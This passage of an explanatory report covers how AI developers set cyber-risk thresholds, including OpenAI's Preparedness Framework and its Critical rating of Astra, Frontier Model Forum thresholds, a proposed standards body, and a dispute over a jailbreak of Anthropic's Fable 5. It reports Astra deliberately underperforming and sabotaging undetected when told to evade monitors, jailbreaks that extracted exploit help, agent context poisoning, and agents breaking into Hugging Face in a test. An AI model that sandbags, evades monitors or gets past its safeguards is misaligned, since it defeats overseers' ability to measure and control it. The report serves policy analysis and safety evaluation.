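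All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK's categories, but the researchers had searched the summaries for things that ATT&CK could describe, so the fit doesn't show that AI has brought nothing new. They argue that ATT&CK has no identifiers for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack or decides where to go next, and they want MITRE to add categories for such behavior. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports other research in which AI made familiar attacks faster and larger without replacing them.

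In October 2026, MITRE added techniques that involve AI to ATT&CK in version 20. It also added an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, which exposed the records of 195 million taxpayers, according to VentureBeat. New techniques can show that an attacker used AI for a particular action, but a list of separate actions can't as easily show that nobody was supervising the steps between them. MITRE's Attack Flow, a separate tool for diagramming how the steps of an incident connect, may be a better place to record that.

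### ATLAS and attacks on AI

MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), for attacks on AI systems. It borrows much of ATT&CK's structure, including tactics such as Reconnaissance. In MITRE's data file for ATLAS, that tactic includes finding out what AI the victim uses so that the attacker can target it.

Security companies have helped write ATLAS, as they did CVSS. Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques. One is AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker changes an agent's answers or actions by tampering with the information it relies on.

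A criminal who poisons the memory of a bank's AI assistant is using a technique listed in ATLAS. If the criminal instead uses an AI model to break into a bank that has no AI, the steps of the break-in belong in ATT&CK. A jailbreak can lead from one kind of attack to the other, because someone who jailbreaks a model may then use it to attack others. ATLAS can classify the jailbreak, but it has no scale for how much the model then helps the attacker. The same technique could work on a model that can barely write a phishing email and on one that can take over a company's network.

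## OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyber capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, released on December 18, 2023, was the first version of its frontier safety framework. Unlike ATLAS, it rated how capable a model is, with four levels for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. It described cyber risk as harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, the same three losses that CVSS measures. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

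Sixteen months after the first version, OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. In August 2026, the company had to decide for the first time whether one of its models had reached Critical.

### The definitions

A "hardened" target is one that its makers or owners have set up to resist attack. In outline, the cyber levels are:

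| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model helps attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation | Dropped |
| Medium | It makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Dropped |
| High | Without human help, it finds valuable flaws in hardened targets and shows they can be exploited, or it carries out such an attack from a detailed plan | It removes limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
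| Critical | Without human help, it builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels, across all software projects", or it invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | The same, except that the zero-day exploits need only work "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |

Nobody could have tested a model on all software, so the first route to Critical was close to unreachable in 2023. Version 2 made it easier to reach and check but still left a lot to judgment, because OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one has to be.

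The High level changed too. OpenAI's 2023 example of a valuable exploit was one that takes over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. Version 2 also rates a model High if it automates ordinary attacks in large numbers. A model that could break into one well-defended browser by itself would have been High under the first version, but would be partway to Critical under the second.

OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they had played no practical part in its work. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that they could be called non-functional, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous a model was on a scale from 0 to 4. With only High and Critical left, neither a harmless model nor one just short of High gets a public label. OpenAI still publishes test scores, though, so outsiders who read them can follow progress between levels.

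### What each level required

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. If a model reached Critical without safeguards, OpenAI also needed "dependable evidence" that it would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone told it to.

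Version 2 dropped the second rating. OpenAI now considered it a flawed approach to run the same capability tests again on a model with its safeguards switched on, and preferred to assess each safeguard separately. The new test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model at High in cyber, OpenAI requires:

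- security controls that protect the model during development
- safeguards against misuse before it is available outside the company
- safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own, before large-scale use inside the company

The only requirement for Critical was that OpenAI "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical. It called the cyber thresholds especially worrying because cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

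The same people decide under both versions. OpenAI's leadership appoints staff to a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and can do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and in version 2 its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports.

Version 2 weakened some outside checks. The first version said independent auditors would check the ratings and called for safety drills at least once a year. Version 2 promises outside testing of a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides a release warrants it and a tester is available, and gives drills a lower priority.

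The first version also assigned a Preparedness team to run the tests and report every month. Version 2 does not list the team among those who take part in decisions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

### If a rival releases a risky model

Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released such a model, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and publish information to support its claim that they are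 stronger.

These conditions should prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards in secret or abandoning them completely. But being more careful than a careless rival doesn't require much, so the least cautious developer could end up setting the minimum for OpenAI.

The clause also makes safeguards depend on a comparison with competitors, which changes as they catch up. Elsewhere, the framework avoids this by using a fixed baseline. To decide whether a danger is new enough to track, OpenAI asks whether people could already have caused the same harm with older tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI did not invoke the rival clause in its August and September 2026 announcements about its first Critical model.

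### From High to "cannot rule out"

On January 23, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would reach the High cyber level "soon", according to HackerNoob.tips' *OpenAI Signals Imminent Cybersecurity High Threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex Transforms Defensive Security* (2026). OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February. This was apparently GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, since AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.4, from March, as an extension of those developed for GPT-5.3-Codex. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also High.

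OpenAI had much less warning about possible Critical capabilities. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule them out in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. The company's 2023 framework had described an imaginary case in which staff forecast Critical cyber risk six months ahead and the company stopped training the model until safeguards were ready. OpenAI had already built Astra by the time it identified the possible risk.

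OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It isolated Astra's test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor all of its work as an agent. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organizations test the model.

### The slowdown and the planned revision

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra.

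OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

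OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training and release together and to suit more capable models. It cited Astra and a July 2026 test in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023.

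According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had not been monitoring the model behind the break-in because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any policy that ties safeguards to measured capability has this weakness. If the measurement is too low, the safeguards will be too weak, and the developer may discover the error only after an accident.

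OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on September 3, lists the tests. Some used publicly known flaws. One of these, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how close a model gets to running its own code. Astra scored 100 percent, even at its lowest effort setting.

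OpenAI gave that result little weight because Astra may have seen the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit its assigned flaw from 2023, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra achieved full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two zero-days.

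Other results also showed a large improvement. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests in this table.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out what programs do without their source code (up to four tries) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's own systems, mostly through zero-days | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
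| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra often failed at some of this work. It scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn 869 known flaws into working exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In Irregular's smaller tests of single skills, it always succeeded at exploiting flaws and simulating network attacks but avoided detection only 52 percent of the time.

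The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's experts, who gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a widely used browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defenses and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

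These tests show that Astra could find zero-days and build exploits without human guidance. Whether Astra could do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" is less clear. OpenAI's experts reported two hardened targets but named neither. Irregular's successes broaden the evidence, with zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

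OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". The system card gives cutoff scores for OpenAI's biology tests but none for its cyber tests, so readers cannot tell from the scores where High ended and Critical began. OpenAI also did not say which of the two routes Astra had taken to Critical, though most of its evidence concerns the zero-day route.

A company that wanted to avoid the label could have made a respectable case from Irregular's findings. OpenAI applied the stricter reading to itself.

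### What users could do at release

OpenAI released Astra to the public two days after calling it Critical, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. A small group of testers got access to those abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to verified defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. On OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 percent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a wider set of advanced cyber requests.

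Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak attempts, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test measured the model alone, without the filters OpenAI adds around it. Four outside companies tried to jailbreak the protected version and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

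Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API would stop.

OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading the model's written reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this had become less reliable than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI had found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules when nobody asked it to, and other tests suggested that it was less inclined. But the rating system relies on models trying their best, so a future model that hid its abilities could receive too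 low a level.

The difference between High and Critical affected which safeguards OpenAI used within the same family of models. When OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, it rated both High and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models.

### No revised framework so far

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026. It judged Astra by the April 2025 definition, and there is no sign that it has changed the High or Critical cyber definitions since. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from training to release. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on frontier safety laws and covers how the company assesses large-scale risks.

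OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Instead, it announced the revision eleven days after it could no longer rule that level out, and it released Astra under the old version.

### Whether the level worked

OpenAI's critics and defenders can both find support in these events. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do. OpenAI acted before it was sure, accepted delays in a competitive market and told the public within a day. It could have redefined Critical to avoid the label, but it applied wording that was almost sixteen months old.

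The Hugging Face break-in also accounts for part of OpenAI's response, however. OpenAI has described the two-week training pause as a response to that incident, and the company probably would have tightened security at its research sites even without a Critical level. The framework's effect is clearer in the measures specific to Astra: monitoring of all its tool use from August 7, a pause on Astra projects that did not meet the new rules, and limits on its release.

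The other reading is that OpenAI decided what Critical would mean in practice only when it had a Critical model to sell. This is persuasive about the response to a Critical model, but less so about the definition of Critical. When CISA gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws, the agencies knew the deadline before they knew which flaws it would cover. In version 2 of its framework, by contrast, OpenAI said only that it would halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. It then spent 25 days strengthening its safeguards while smaller-scale work on Astra continued. On September 1, it declared in a single announcement that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

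The promised halt therefore never formally took effect. While OpenAI was still working on the safeguards, Astra was only possibly Critical, and by the time the company had confirmed the rating, it considered the safeguards sufficient. They may well have been, and the partial pauses may have achieved much of the purpose of a full halt. But although OpenAI has described what it did for Astra, its framework doesn't set out a general Critical standard, so outsiders have no earlier benchmark to compare those safeguards with.

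## The thresholds of other AI companies and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI and its main competitors compare their thresholds through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a nonprofit industry group. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Members fund it through fees and supply the representatives on its operating board, according to the FMF's *Our mission*. The FMF says it does not lobby.

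The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and to acknowledge publicly that they pose risks. Most hospitals, banks and power companies could not qualify, though attackers may use members' models against them. Royds made a similar complaint about CVE's first board.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published on February 13, is the group's first guide to applying frontier safety frameworks to a single kind of risk. It compares four ways to set a threshold. The computing power used to train a model is the easiest to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. A direct estimate of risk is closest to what matters but the hardest to make reliably. Most members instead set thresholds by what a model can do, while Meta sets them by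 what attackers could achieve with it.

### What five companies count as dangerous

The table gives the wording in force in January 2026, except for Anthropic, whose entry reflects its policy of July 2026.

| Company | Cyber threshold, in outline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The model gives a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge, "material uplift" in finding new high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Formal trigger for safeguards |
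| Anthropic | Apparently none. Until February 2026 it watched for the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks | Formerly a watched capability, never a formal trigger |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Formal trigger for safeguards |
| Meta | Any of three outcomes: an automated break-in to a well-protected company network; automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software; or widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | Formal trigger. Meta stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
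| Microsoft | High: meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled attacker in highly disruptive attacks. Critical: the same for a low-skilled attacker exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies against hardened targets for an expert | Formal trigger. The level informs decisions about safeguards and release |

These definitions can lead companies to classify the same model differently. Suppose a computer science student asks a model to attack a popular, fully updated browser, and by morning the model has found a new flaw and built a working exploit for $500. The model crosses Amazon's threshold if the student could not have done this with public tools. Meta would consider whether expert teams would have needed a month or more to find the flaw. Microsoft would have to decide how skilled the student is. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much large-scale harm to expect, while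 the exploit would probably not trigger anything under Anthropic's policy.

The labels do not match either. Microsoft uses the same four labels as CVSS, from Low to Critical. It rates a model Critical if the model gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in exploiting major vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to do such work without human help.

The FMF listed Anthropic's cyber entry among its members' thresholds, although Anthropic had not adopted it as one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the Anthropic policy then in force. Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were "not clear at present". It reasoned that by the time models had such cyber abilities, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary,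 for example because defenders used the same abilities.

Anthropic replaced the policy eleven days after the FMF's guide came out, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but apparently none specifically for cyberattacks. Anthropic has cyber safeguards, including the filters on Claude Fable 5, but it has not published a level of ability at which it promises to strengthen them.

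### The two consensus thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum sees company policies converging on two questions. One is whether a model can significantly help people with limited security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is whether an AI system can carry out an attack from beginning to end without people.

Help for non-experts increases the number of people who can attack, because a model can supply the knowledge and troubleshooting they lack. Full automation means attackers are no longer limited by their own time, because a system that needs no operator can work continuously on many targets at once. A model could cross either threshold without crossing the other. It might teach beginners to break into systems without being able to complete an attack alone, or it might be able to complete attacks alone but be available only to a few experts.

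The FMF calls this "an emerging consensus in the cybersecurity community", but its evidence is mostly the policies of its own six members, and those policies match the two thresholds only loosely. Only Microsoft's definitions mention low-skilled attackers. Amazon's definition describes a moderately skilled attacker, and Google DeepMind's does not mention skill at all. Only OpenAI's and Meta's policies explicitly mention complete automation.

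Members agree more closely on finding new vulnerabilities. Five of the six entries, all but Google DeepMind's, mention zero-days or new high-value flaws. The FMF calls their discovery a "critical escalation point," which OpenAI's Astra has already passed, but does not make it one of the two core thresholds.

### The resemblance to biological-weapons thresholds

METR proposed the general idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces such policies to three texts from late 2023: Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework and METR's introduction to the idea. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. METR found that twelve companies had done so by December 2025.

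Those companies needed thresholds for several dangers at once, and their cyber wording often resembles their wording on biological and chemical weapons.

| Company | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift", beyond public research or tools, for a non-expert | "Material uplift", beyond public research or tools, for a moderately skilled attacker |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
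| Microsoft (High) | "Meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person making a known weapon | "Meaningful uplift" to a low-to-medium skilled attacker |
| OpenAI (Critical, one of two routes) | The model completes the engineering of a biological threat "without human intervention" | The model builds zero-day exploits "without human intervention" |

There seems to be no direct record that anyone copied a biological threshold into a cyber one, and the companies may have written both from a common template. But Anthropic's older policy had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction while its cyber entry was still under study, which suggests that the biological thresholds were more settled. The FMF also notes that the two cyber thresholds parallel those for other dangers.

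Companies seem to have learned from each other's drafts too. Microsoft's High level mentions "novel zero-day exploit chains" and "complex malware", as did Anthropic's old entry. Microsoft's Critical level, like OpenAI's, refers to "novel" strategies against "hardened targets", an idea OpenAI had used in 2023, before the Seoul agreement.

The template may suit biology better than cybersecurity. Very few people can make a biological weapon, so it makes sense to ask whether a model would let a beginner do it. Many skilled people already attack computer systems every day, and defenders can use much of the same help from a model to find and repair flaws. A cyber threshold therefore has to account for how a model changes the work of skilled attackers and defenders.

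### "Significant" uplift and "best practice" security

The Frontier Model Forum admits that its members have not agreed on what counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, so each developer has to use its own judgment. It acknowledges that this makes safety standards harder to compare between companies.

Suppose that in a trial, 2 percent of beginners complete a practice attack with a search engine and 8 percent complete it with an AI model. One company could call that a fourfold increase, while another could point out that 92 percent still failed. If 10,000 beginners tried, 600 more would succeed with the model than with the search engine. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh many small gains against a large gain for one attacker.

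The choice of baseline also matters. Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond what other public tools provide, and those tools could include rival AI models. If five successive releases each help attackers 10 percent more than the best tool before them, each increase may look immaterial, but the fifth model is 61 percent more helpful than the original tools. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". It also warns that a company that keeps a fixed baseline could fall behind competitors that do not. The Forum had not settled the question in 2025.

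Several thresholds also depend on whether a model can defeat a "patched", "hardened" or "state of the art" target, but the FMF found limited agreement on what such "best practice" security looks like. Meta gives fully patched systems and multi-factor authentication as examples. These are useful minimum requirements, but they leave out much of what protects a real network, such as staff who notice intruders quickly.

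Members also measure ability differently. The FMF lists nine public tests that members have cited, though it says the list is incomplete. Only two are listed for more than one member, and one of those, SWE-bench Verified, tests ordinary programming. Results on the same test can be hard to compare because developers give their models different tools and instructions.

Companies have reasons for keeping the wording loose. Microsoft says that qualitative thresholds provide "important flexibility" while methods for assessing these risks are still being learned. Anthropic says it cannot yet describe in great detail the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold, and acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

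These are fair objections to fixing a test score years in advance, since models may soon outgrow the test, but they are weaker objections to defining the terms. Magic, an AI company outside the FMF, has published a numerical cyber threshold. A model crosses it if, for example, it makes finding new zero-days at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert, or if there is a substantial chance that, with its help, a talented computer science undergraduate could break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. Magic's figures may be wrong and would be hard to test, but critics can dispute a factor of ten more easily than a word like "significant".

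### Skilled attackers

Magic's threshold also differs from the consensus by covering experts. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members' policies generally do not address highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and pay more attention to international norms.

The first reason was stronger before models such as Mythos Preview approached the skill of top human researchers. Even in 2025, the spying group GTG-1002 found it worthwhile to use an AI agent. The argument about norms may hold for destructive attacks by governments, but it gives little reassurance about espionage.

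The biological thresholds cannot explain the gap in the cyber thresholds, because several of them cover experts. Anthropic's older policy had a separate level for models that substantially helped state weapons programs, and Meta's policy includes outcomes for high-skilled groups. In cyber, the consensus kept the threshold for beginners but replaced the one for experts with one for full automation. Microsoft is a partial exception among FMF members, since its Critical level includes help for a "well-resourced and expert actor".

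A model could be too hard for beginners to use and unable to finish an attack alone, yet double the number of networks an intelligence agency can break into. Such a model would cross neither consensus threshold. It might also need different safeguards, because filters that stop a beginner may not stop a government that can steal the model itself. Anthropic makes this distinction for biological weapons and recommends stronger protection against theft where well-resourced teams are the danger. At its threshold for automated research, it recommends that a developer argue convincingly that no users, even those backed by leading states, have become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

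### From company policies to codes and laws

Agreements among FMF members can spread without a vote on a standard. Companies discuss thresholds inside the FMF, which then describes their common features as a consensus. A company writing its first policy can borrow from that description or from METR's comparison of existing policies. Each new policy that uses the same terms makes them look more established, much as adoption strengthened CVE. But shared terms are less useful when every company measures them differently.

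Similar ideas have entered regulation. METR quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes the cyber danger partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers and also mentions automated discovery of vulnerabilities. The code predates the FMF's cyber guide, so any influence came from earlier policies or from experts advising both sides.

The code goes further in requiring signatories to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. "Sufficient uplift" would be hard to defend as measurable. OpenAI's cyber scale has had no higher level left to reach since Astra became Critical, though the company may address that in its separate Frontier Governance Framework.

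California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define their own thresholds, so a company's choice of words becomes part of its legal duties. The law defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight", if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that helps a person run a devastating cyberattack does not clearly fit either description, because the first is about weapons and the second is about attacks the model carries out itself.

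### A standards body of the companies' own

The FMF can describe a consensus, but three of its founders now want an organization that sets standards. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He based the proposal on FINRA, the private organization that regulates US brokerage firms under a government agency's supervision.

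OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that they had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, wrote that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against such a body.

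The proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. A detailed Chinese account of The Information's reporting, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises
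- accrediting independent auditors

The organizers had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, but they had not yet approached everyone on it.

SAFA could settle some of what the FMF left open by defining "significant" uplift and accrediting auditors to check it. Companies could then no longer use private interpretations unnoticed. Agreement should also be easier than it was for CVSS because so few developers are involved. But Stan reports no details of any enforcement powers, and without them a company that disliked a result might leave, as Microsoft and other vendors left MITRE's evaluations.

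Critics worry about who would write the rules. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. 李 reports fears that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who may have little say in its standards. Meta and many of those developers would probably not be assessed in the first round, but SAFA would write the criteria for when their models need assessment. Someone who had worked with the FMF doubted that a new organization would solve the problem, since companies and politicians sometimes create one mainly to answer public concern.

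SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. When the September reports came out, the organizers had not decided who could join.

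## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Before reports of SAFA appeared, some of the same companies had begun to write a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale came out of a June 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government over how serious one jailbreak was.

On June 9, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work and made Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, available to the public. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

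Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's most advanced models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

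At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m., it had switched off both models for everyone.

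### What the two sides were measuring

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A narrow jailbreak unblocks only a few forbidden tasks, while a universal one unblocks a wide range. Anthropic wrote that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to every company, nobody could release a new model.

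Anthropic later published its test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against the controls. The letter described Anthropic's most capable models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks" (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune). Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026),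 though most had presumably not read Amazon's report.

Officials disagreed. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had passed the bar set by Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

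Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. Officials seem to have worried about what else might come out of a system that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's tests are good evidence about whether other models could match the jailbreak's output, but weaker evidence about what else the system might produce, because results on easy flaws do not show how much a stronger model could do with harder ones. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's description of the report supports this. The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence and did not explain its concern in the letter.

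The design of Fable 5's safeguards made the disagreement harder to settle. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic calls these a safety margin. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filters only for requests within this margin. But a user whose request is refused cannot tell whether it was dangerous or only close to something dangerous, so any way around a refusal looks to outsiders like a failure of the safeguards.

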